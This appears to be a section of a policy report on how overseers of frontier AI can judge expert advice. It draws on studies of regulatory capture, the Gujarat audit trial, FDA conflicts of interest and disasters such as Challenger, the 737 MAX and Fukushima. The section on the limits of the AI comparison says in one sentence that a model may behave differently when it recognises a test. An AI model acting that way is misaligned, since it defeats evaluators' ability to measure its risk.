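Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies were trying to influence American rules. They held 17 interviews, one with a group. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

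Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews; influence over academics came up in 10, selective release of information in nine, and the status of company leaders in seven. Only one expert mentioned information overload.

A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. A legislator with a good technical advisor might win the technical argument but lose the wider one if the company has already narrowed the question. The same staffer thought that more technical expertise made congressional offices somewhat less likely to propose the most extreme rules. The experts may have brought the industry's outlook with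 them, or they may have recognised ideas that would not work, which is the ambiguity Carpenter warned about.

Most of the experts feared that influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The counts show what informed people had noticed, but are weak evidence of how much each method changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers showed the experts a list of methods before asking which mattered. Nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so there was little enforcement for companies to influence. Some experts expected more people to move between government and industry once rules arrived, and the moves of 2026 fit that prediction.

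In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The list is a useful guide to what companies try, but the count does not show that any of these attempts changed a law, and it depends on what journalists chose to report.

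### Do companies flood regulators with evidence?

American agencies generally have to invite and consider written public comments on the rules they propose. If companies overwhelm regulators as Wagner described, these comments are one place to look for evidence of it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared its output with comments they had annotated by hand.

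| Who sent the comment | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies speak from experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

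They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because the comparison holds length constant, while Wagner's concern is total volume, and businesses sent more of these comments than any other group (709). The study also counts citations, so a company that cited nothing but described its own unpublished tests, which are the hardest evidence for a regulator to check, would appear to have supplied no evidence.

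The study could not measure whether the comments changed anything, because many of the proposals had not yet led to rules. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses had more influence than others on final rules in several fields. Another study they cite examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency's reference to a comment is therefore weak evidence that the comment had influence. Companies can also make their case through private meetings, lobbyists and congressional hearings, where they don't have to cite sources.

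### Could safety advocates capture advice too?

Some critics think the greater danger comes from donors and researchers who believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many interests besides AI companies could sway a central AI regulator. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture covers only industry, but an overseer can look for the same four routes of influence from other groups.

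Money is plainly one influence on advice. Donors who worry about catastrophe fund evaluators, researchers and some congressional fellows. The right test of bias is whether people with such funding find more danger than equally skilled people without it, but nobody seems to have run that test. The simplest version of the charge is that this funding leads people to exaggerate danger. METR's record doesn't fit that, since it depends on donations yet agreed several times in 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's current models was low.

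Safety groups are less able to shape advice by controlling information, since the companies own the models and most of the data. In the comment study, civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. If that would count as overload from a company, it should count as overload from them too. Their own work made up about 14% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. But just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all the citations that commenters made to their own work, and these included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. The study gives no figure for how many of the 13 work on AI safety.

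The charge is strongest when it concerns shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found that many evaluators and company employees belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI risk, and warned of a "monoculture". This supports two different complaints, that evaluators are too friendly with the companies and that both groups care too much about catastrophe. A focus on catastrophe may also suit a company. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic proposed a federal bill under which the government would act only on imminent risks of disaster, leaving out most of the everyday harm AI does.

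None of this shows that safety advocates have captured anyone. Under Carpenter's test, an accuser would have to say which risks deserved more attention and show that the advocates had diverted attention from them. Wei and colleagues point out that companies make accusations of capture when it suits their interests, citing research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating the market for hired rides.

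### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a firm they choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests a different arrangement on 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. Working with the state's regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

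The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover the cost of taking the samples properly.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat visits earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

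Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly in the factories where the pool paid them, so the improvement came from the new arrangement rather than from better auditors.

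Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the worst sites, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit and could now identify them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other, because auditors could have kept the extra money if only their pay had risen, and factories could still have chosen a lenient firm if repeat visits had been the only change. Other evidence from the trial suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

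Gujarat's old system already required auditors to renew their licences every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licences. Almost three in ten audits were still false. Several of the American proposals for independent AI verification organisations rely mainly on licensing, and Gujarat's experience suggests that this will achieve little while the company still chooses and pays the checker.

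Competition did not help either. Factories could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors evidently had not taken them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators to compete for AI companies' business. It acknowledges that these regulators might help their customers cheat, but argues that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. That may be true of businesses that use AI, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government would have about as many regulators to watch as frontier companies.

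Repeat visits would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat's auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. If an AI company preserved the exact version of the model, a second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests, which would expose invented or selectively reported results but not reveal that both teams had used a poor test. Gujarat's factories also had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator could close them down. Few AI overseers can yet impose a comparable penalty.

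### Financial ties on drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective. The experts vote individually and declare their interests, so researchers can compare the votes of those who have ties to companies with the votes of those who don't.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study examined the financial ties of nearly 1,400 FDA advisory committee members who voted between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company and no competitor, the odds were about five times those of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

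A member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way has about a 60% chance of voting favourably with the ordinary tie, and about an 83% chance with the advisory board seat. These results are not experimental, so the ties may not account for the whole difference. Companies may recruit experts who already like their products, and a member who has worked with a drug may know things about it that the others do not.

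Ties to a company change a committee's decisions more when more members have them. If 13 members vote independently, each with an even chance of saying yes, the committee approves half the time. If one member has an ordinary tie to the company, the chance of approval rises to only about 52%. If all 13 do, it rises to about 77%. An AI panel could therefore include one or two knowledgeable people with ties with little effect on its decisions, but twelve company leaders on a council of thirteen could have a much larger effect.

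The finding about ties to competitors applies less well to AI. A drug committee votes on one company's product, so a member's tie to a rival can bias them against it. Ties to OpenAI and Google might offset each other if a panel were judging an OpenAI model, but not if it were judging a rule that both companies disliked.

Declarations of interests also miss many indirect ties to industry. Besides scientists, each FDA committee normally includes a patient representative and a consumer representative, who seldom take money from drug companies themselves. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) traced the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active. At 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11% of the meetings,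 the group's funders included the company whose drug was under review.

Members often did not disclose these links at the meeting. The FDA's form covers them under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the links affected votes. An AI panel that asks members only about salaries and shares could similarly overlook one whose institute relies on computing power donated by a company.

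*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) describes how the FDA regularly issued waivers that let experts with conflicts of interest take part. An AI panel that did the same would need to publish its waivers, so that others could see how often it had judged the need for an expert to outweigh the conflict. Kanter and Mankowitz report that the FDA has never published one type of waiver, which it issues at 27% of meetings.

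### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard and probably the most common. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in 2005 with jars of coins. One participant saw a jar briefly from a distance and had to guess how much money it held. Another, the advisor, could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure.

Advisors who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisors who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did.

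Guessers who knew about the conflict lowered the figure they heard, but by less than the advisors had inflated it. They ended up less accurate and earned less than guessers who did not know, while their advisors earned more. The researchers suggested that some advisors may have exaggerated because they expected the guesser to discount their advice, and that others may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the guesser had been warned.

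Unlike participants in the coin-guessing experiment, an engineer who advises a board has a reputation to protect and will meet the directors again. The result also depends on the advisor being unable to avoid the conflict of interest. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisors could choose whether to accept a conflict. When they had to disclose their choice, most avoided the conflict and gave better advice.

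Disclosure therefore seems to help when it leads someone to give up a tie to the company, or lets an overseer choose another advisor. It helps much less when an overseer can only guess how much to discount the advisor's findings. A panel that publishes its members' declarations of interest should use them to decide who sits out a vote, as the European Medicines Agency does.

### Using experts who have ties

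Excluding everyone with ties to an AI company would leave overseers short of advisors. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. They propose more narrowly that people should not evaluate a company in which they or their close relatives own shares, and that an organisation evaluating a company should not also sell it advice on fixing what it finds. Overseers could adopt both rules now without losing many people, since someone with shares in one developer could still examine another.

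For the rest, an overseer can choose which jobs to give to experts with ties. The minister who starts with a 30% probability that a model is dangerous might have two advisors to choose from. One judges correctly 80% of the time but has a tie to the company and keeps quiet about a quarter of the dangers found. The other has no tie but judges correctly only 70% of the time.

| Advisor | Probability of danger after a "dangerous" report | After a "safe" report |
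|---|---|---|
| Skilled, no tie | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Skilled, but hides a quarter of the dangers found | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Less skilled, no tie | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The tie makes the skilled advisor's reassurance less credible but not their warnings, because it gives them no reason to invent a danger. The minister should therefore want people with company ties to search for problems, but should ask someone else before accepting that there are none. An advisor whose funding depends on finding danger has the opposite incentive, so their report of "safe" deserves more weight. The figures are invented, and reassurance from an advisor who hid most of the dangers would be nearly useless.

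A written plan can make it harder to hide things. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluator to record the question, the methods and the evidence required before testing begins, and to explain any later change. An evaluator who drops an awkward test halfway through then leaves a record that a non-expert can find. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding documents. A board or ministry could put both conditions into its next contract.

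Some parts of the Gujarat system could also start before there are enough evaluators to assign at random. An overseer could use its own budget to pay evaluators a fixed fee that covers proper work, and hire a second team to repeat a random sample of tests. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical staff in government, which would enlarge the pool of evaluators over several years.

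These measures deal mainly with money and information, so they would do little about a shared outlook. An evaluator assigned at random from a like-minded group would still share the group's views. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought cultural capture had no targeted remedy. An overseer can at least let people from other fields choose some of the questions. A hospital's network manager, for example, could not test a frontier model but might ask about a failure that nobody in AI had considered.

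## What went wrong with technical advice in other industries?

After a spacecraft breaks up or a reactor melts down, investigators can question witnesses and read internal memos, so they often learn who knew about the danger and whom they told. No public inquiry of that kind appears to have examined a frontier AI company. Inquiries in other industries are useful to AI overseers because they record, sometimes hour by hour, how technical advice failed to reach or persuade the people in charge.

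### Challenger: an objection that never reached the top

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed those joints, and NASA had known since 1982 that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle.

Two NASA officials, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, were at the top of the chain that approved each space shuttle launch. They relied on reviews that started with contractors such as Thiokol and went up through the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of damaged seals, then waived it six times in a row. Neither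 Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. They feared that the rubber O-rings, stiffened by the cold, would seal the joints too slowly. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

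Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled, and Mulloy complained that NASA might have to wait until April. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by keeping to its advice. Its managers instead asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend launching. When they rejoined the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

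Later that night Mulloy and his boss telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters. They did not mention the seals, an issue Mulloy considered settled at his own level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

Normally a contractor had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not, because hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights without ever destroying a shuttle. Statisticians later put the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, the temperature at launch, at 13% or more. If the true figure was near 13%, the flight would probably have succeeded, so nobody could have proved beforehand that it would fail, even though it was not safe. With evidence like that, the decision depends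 on which side has to prove its case, and an overseer can settle that before the meeting without knowing any engineering.

The managers also looked at the data in a misleading way. They compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage. Some of that damage had occurred at 53°F and some at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make no difference. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage:

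| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had not mattered, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was only about one in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the cutoff between warm and cold was chosen after seeing the results. Even so, a manager who knew nothing about rubber could have asked for the data on the flights without damage.

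The participants disagreed about why Thiokol changed its advice. Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider, and Lund and the senior vice president remembered a calm discussion of the facts. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

### NASA's reforms and the loss of Columbia

Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the conference call, and they were in a weak position to object anyway. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall's head of quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, whose department's work the safety staff had to check.

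The Presidential Commission recommended a safety office outside the shuttle programme, with a head who reported directly to NASA's top official, and NASA created one. The commission also wanted a new safety panel to report to the shuttle's programme manager. GAO noted that NASA instead put the panel under the new head of safety, which officials thought would make it more independent.

The reforms did not last. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA, under pressure to save money, cut its safety staff and handed more work to contractors. NASA then relied more on the contractors' judgement and had fewer people to check it. Some of the remaining safety engineers held two or three posts at once, with built-in conflicts of interest.

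In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the damage. Managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but only the pictures could have shown how serious the damage was. As with Challenger, the engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe.

Without pictures of the damage, the engineers estimated it using a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the standard debris in the model's database. They stressed the uncertainty to the manager who would brief the mission's leaders. The manager gave a short oral summary without their charts, mentioned the uncertainty, and said nothing so far suggested a danger to the flight. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. Columbia broke up on its return to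 Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

No safety representatives were on the call about Challenger. They attended the meetings about Columbia, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they listened and agreed. NASA had not given them the staff or independence to challenge anyone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: checks delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an American airliner is safe enough to carry passengers. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined this arrangement in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that did this work. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned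 two technical staff to each Boeing programme.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, but during development extended it to low speeds and made it much more forceful. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a wrong reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened shortly after take-off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

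The reviewers concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. The FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, but later delegated it to Boeing. Boeing did not update some of its documents when it extended the software, and its description of MCAS was scattered across several others. Some FAA staff may have been briefed, but the reviewers never saw what the briefings contained. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of it.

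Boeing's safety case assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if the MCAS software went wrong. At 0.27 degrees a second, the software would have moved part of the tail by only about one degree in that time, which a pilot could easily correct. The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect, and part of it dated back to the 1960s. The reviewers found no studies that supported the figure, and working airline pilots had taken much longer to respond in other research. Anybody at the FAA could have asked where the figure came from, even without an engineering degree.

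Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could have raised such doubts, but they normally had to try to resolve a problem inside the company before taking it to the agency. The reviewers also found signs that these employees faced undue pressure.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed "regulatory capture" as well as Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more cautious. Regulators around the world delegate work to manufacturers, and the reviewers did not think this was unsafe in itself if the regulator stays involved. They believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

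Understaffing could explain much of what the reviewers found, without any intention to favour Boeing. But the House investigation also found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Understaffing cannot explain that, so it is better evidence of capture.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House staff replied that if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash within five months, the rules were at fault.

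In its review of the aircraft, the FAA identified the single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues. It let the MAX fly again in late 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they detected a problem. That December, Congress kept the system of delegation but required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them, gave the agency a say in which of their employees could act for it, and introduced penalties for pressuring those employees. In 2024, an expert panel that Congress requested found that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees harder, but could still retaliate through their pay or by choosing whom to lay off temporarily.

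### Fukushima: a regulator that knew less than the company

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" in its 2012 report.

The main overseer was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the agency knew less about nuclear plants than the companies it regulated, and that the companies therefore largely decided what the rules would require.

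In the early 1990s, an official Japanese safety panel considered whether nuclear plants should prepare for a long loss of power. The panel thought this unnecessary and asked the power companies to draft the reasons. In 2008, engineers at Tepco, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far above the roughly six metres the plant could withstand. Tepco's managers asked for more research instead of building defences. They gave the nuclear regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height arrived.

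The agency also failed to act on what it did know. The commission found that by 2006 both the agency and Tepco knew a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but the agency did not order Tepco to address the risk. It had also learned of measures American plants had adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to cope with a sudden loss of equipment, and did not pass them on. For decades officials had told the public that the plants were safe, and strict new rules would have suggested otherwise. Better engineers might have seen the danger sooner, but the agency would still have needed to be willing to act.

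Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the economy ministry. A law restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 it absorbed a technical support organisation, which gave it several hundred more in-house specialists. Existing reactors must meet its current standards before they can restart. In 2024 it refused a restart under those standards for the first time, because an active fault might run beneath the reactor at Tsuruga. The previous agency had rarely used such power against an operator.

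### Theranos: eminent directors, but no laboratory specialist

Theranos, an American company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its directors around that time included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, two former senators and a retired general, James Mattis. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon, and an eminent epidemiologist joined later, but no director specialised in laboratory testing.

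Theranos's own machine could perform only a few tests, according to a complaint the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed in 2018. The company ran most of its tests on machines bought from other manufacturers. Mattis testified in 2021 that he had believed Theranos was using its own equipment.

In 2014 a young employee, Tyler Shultz, told Holmes that the machines were failing quality checks. He also told his grandfather George Shultz, a director, who believed Holmes instead. George Shultz was in the position of Goldman's novice. He had to choose between a confident founder and a junior employee, and nobody on the board could tell him which of them was right.

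Some useful checks did not require a specialist. In 2007 Avie Tevanian, a Theranos director who had run software development at Apple, noticed that promised revenue kept failing to appear and asked to see the contracts behind it. He did not get them, and left the board under pressure. Later directors could have asked to compare Theranos's results with an ordinary laboratory's on samples of the same blood. Even then, they might have achieved little, because Holmes controlled nearly all the shareholders' votes and could replace them.

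Outsiders with the right expertise or sources exposed the company. The Wall Street Journal published its first investigation in October 2015. That autumn, after another former employee complained, federal inspectors visited the company's California laboratory and found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate danger. In 2016 regulators withdrew the laboratory's licence and banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

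Theranos did not appoint a group of laboratory specialists as advisors until April 2016, when it was too late. Congress has not required companies that sell medical tests to have a director who understands the tests. In 2024 the US drug regulator, the FDA, adopted a rule that would have let it review more of the tests that laboratories design for themselves, but a federal court struck the rule down in 2025.

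### Aducanumab: the regulator changed the question

The drug aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. The company then analysed more complete data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

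In November 2020, the FDA asked its panel of outside experts whether the successful trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given everything else they knew. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. Within the FDA, the head of the neuroscience office was enthusiastic, while a statistical reviewer thought the trials had not shown a benefit. The panel received the reviewer's analysis, so his doubts reached the people who needed them, unlike the engineers' objection to the Challenger launch.

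The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021. It accepted that the trials left doubt about whether the drug slowed patients' decline, but said that the drug consistently reduced amyloid and that this was "reasonably likely" to help them. American law lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease on this basis if the company then runs another trial to confirm the benefit. Patients had few other treatments, and the agency judged that the likely benefits outweighed the risks. Brain scans had shown swelling or small bleeds in about four in ten patients on the high dose, though many of them had no symptoms.

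Three panel members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Another, David Knopman, had not voted because he had worked on one of the trials.

The FDA had the right to overrule its panel, and its reasons were not absurd. Two later drugs that clear amyloid modestly slowed patients' decline in more convincing trials, which gives some support to the FDA's view of the protein, though not to the claim that aducanumab itself worked. The stronger complaint is that the FDA got a clear answer from the panel on one question, then based its decision on whether a fall in amyloid was enough for approval. It never asked members about that, and an official had told them that the agency was not using amyloid in that way.

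Two House committees reported in 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails within a year, some of which the agency had not properly recorded. The FDA and Biogen had also written the advisory panel's briefing document together. By the time of the report, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had restricted payment for the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Congress has since allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants this kind of approval. The agency can still approve a drug on grounds that its panel never discussed.

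### Five ways for advice to fail

The cases overlap, since Thiokol also knew more about its boosters than NASA did, and Boeing knew more about its software than the FAA did. But each is a clear example of one type of failure that could occur in AI.

| Type of failure | Clearest case | What the overseer could have asked | How it could happen with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice filtered | Challenger | Did anyone object, and did anyone change the advice on its way here? | Managers summarise a risk report for the board |
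| Advice delegated | 737 MAX | What has changed since we handed over this check? | A regulator accepts a developer's own tests |
| Knowledge held by the overseen | Fukushima | Which of your own studies have we not seen? | A government institute relies on the developer to describe a model |
| No expertise at the table | Theranos | Who here could tell if this result were false? | A board has no director who can read an evaluation |
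| Advice overruled | Aducanumab | Did the experts consider the reason you are giving now? | A minister approves a model on grounds that no panel has examined |

A remedy for one type of failure may do nothing for another. Thiokol already had plenty of rocket engineers, but Moore and Aldrich needed to hear from them directly. George Shultz did hear directly from an employee, his own grandson, but nobody on the Theranos board could judge what he said. Hiring more staff might have helped the FAA notice what MCAS had become, but the regulator at Fukushima also failed to act on what it already knew.

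Officials sometimes have good reason to overrule experts, who can be wrong or may not have considered everything the officials have to weigh. The American nuclear regulator can reject its reactor committee's advice but has to answer it publicly. An overseer who wants to keep this freedom can tell the panel beforehand what the decision will depend on, and consult the panel again if those grounds change.

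### Where the comparison with AI is weak

In three of the five cases, a well-understood test could have largely settled the dispute. During the Challenger inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman clamped a piece of O-ring rubber, dipped it in iced water and showed that it was slow to spring back. Theranos's results could be compared with those of an ordinary laboratory, and another trial could have shown whether aducanumab worked. AI evaluators have no equally trusted test of whether a model would do something catastrophic, partly because the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. AI advisors may therefore disagree because nobody knows the answer, even when no one is hiding information.

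Aviation also has a long record of accidents. Airliners had recently suffered about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. If a new aircraft model were as safe as the rest, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in its first half a million flights would be below 2%. Two crashes would therefore be a strong sign that something was wrong with it, even before anyone had found the fault. Frontier AI has no comparable baseline. Developers have disclosed serious incidents, including the break-ins of 2026, but these involved different AI models in different settings, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

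A short record without disasters is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and Mulloy cited those flights as a reason not to change the rules. But a vehicle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights safely about 8% of the time. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an overseer may not learn much about the next model from the current one's clean record.

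These cases are also a biased sample. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but rarely when managers overrule a worried engineer and nothing goes wrong. Nobody knows how often such harmless overrulings happen, so the cases cannot show how much safer an organisation becomes if it always listens. They also make objectors look wiser than they usually are, because Boisjoly and Tyler Shultz turned out to be right. An AI researcher who warns of a catastrophe may be wrong, and an overseer who stopped every release that worried somebody would probably never approve any.

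One advantage AI overseers have is that a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat a disputed test on it before release without risking anyone's life. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how O-rings recover their shape, but when the cold forecast arrived they had less than a day before launch.

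## Can overseers test their advisors against known answers?

A director who cannot follow an engineer's reasoning can still ask the engineer for predictions, record them and check them against what happens. Goldman thought such a track record might be the best evidence a novice can get. To use one, an overseer has to know how to score the predictions and how many are needed for the score to be informative.

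### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average the squares over all *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Some writers, including Huang, subtract the result from 1 so that a higher score is better.

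Suppose a ministry asks two advisors, for each newly released model, how likely it is that outsiders will get round its safeguards within a month. This happens for 70% of models. The first advisor always says 0.9 and scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as saying 0.5 every time. The second always says 0.7 and gets a better score, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An advisor who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect the best score by saying 0.7, so this rule discourages exaggeration.

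Luck can hide the difference over many forecasts. The first advisor scores better by 0.08 when the event happens and worse by 0.32 when it does not, and is worse by 0.04 per forecast on average. This gap has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the standard error of its average after *n* forecasts is 0.18/√n. The ministry needs about 84 resolved forecasts before the average gap exceeds two standard errors. After ten, the worse advisor has a 15% chance of being ahead and a 23% chance of being tied.

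At four forecasts a quarter, collecting 84 would take more than five years. The ministry could ask twenty smaller questions a quarter instead, but the questions need to be reasonably independent, because twenty questions about one model may all turn out the same way for the same reason. Both advisors also have to answer the same questions, or the one who picks easy ones will look better.

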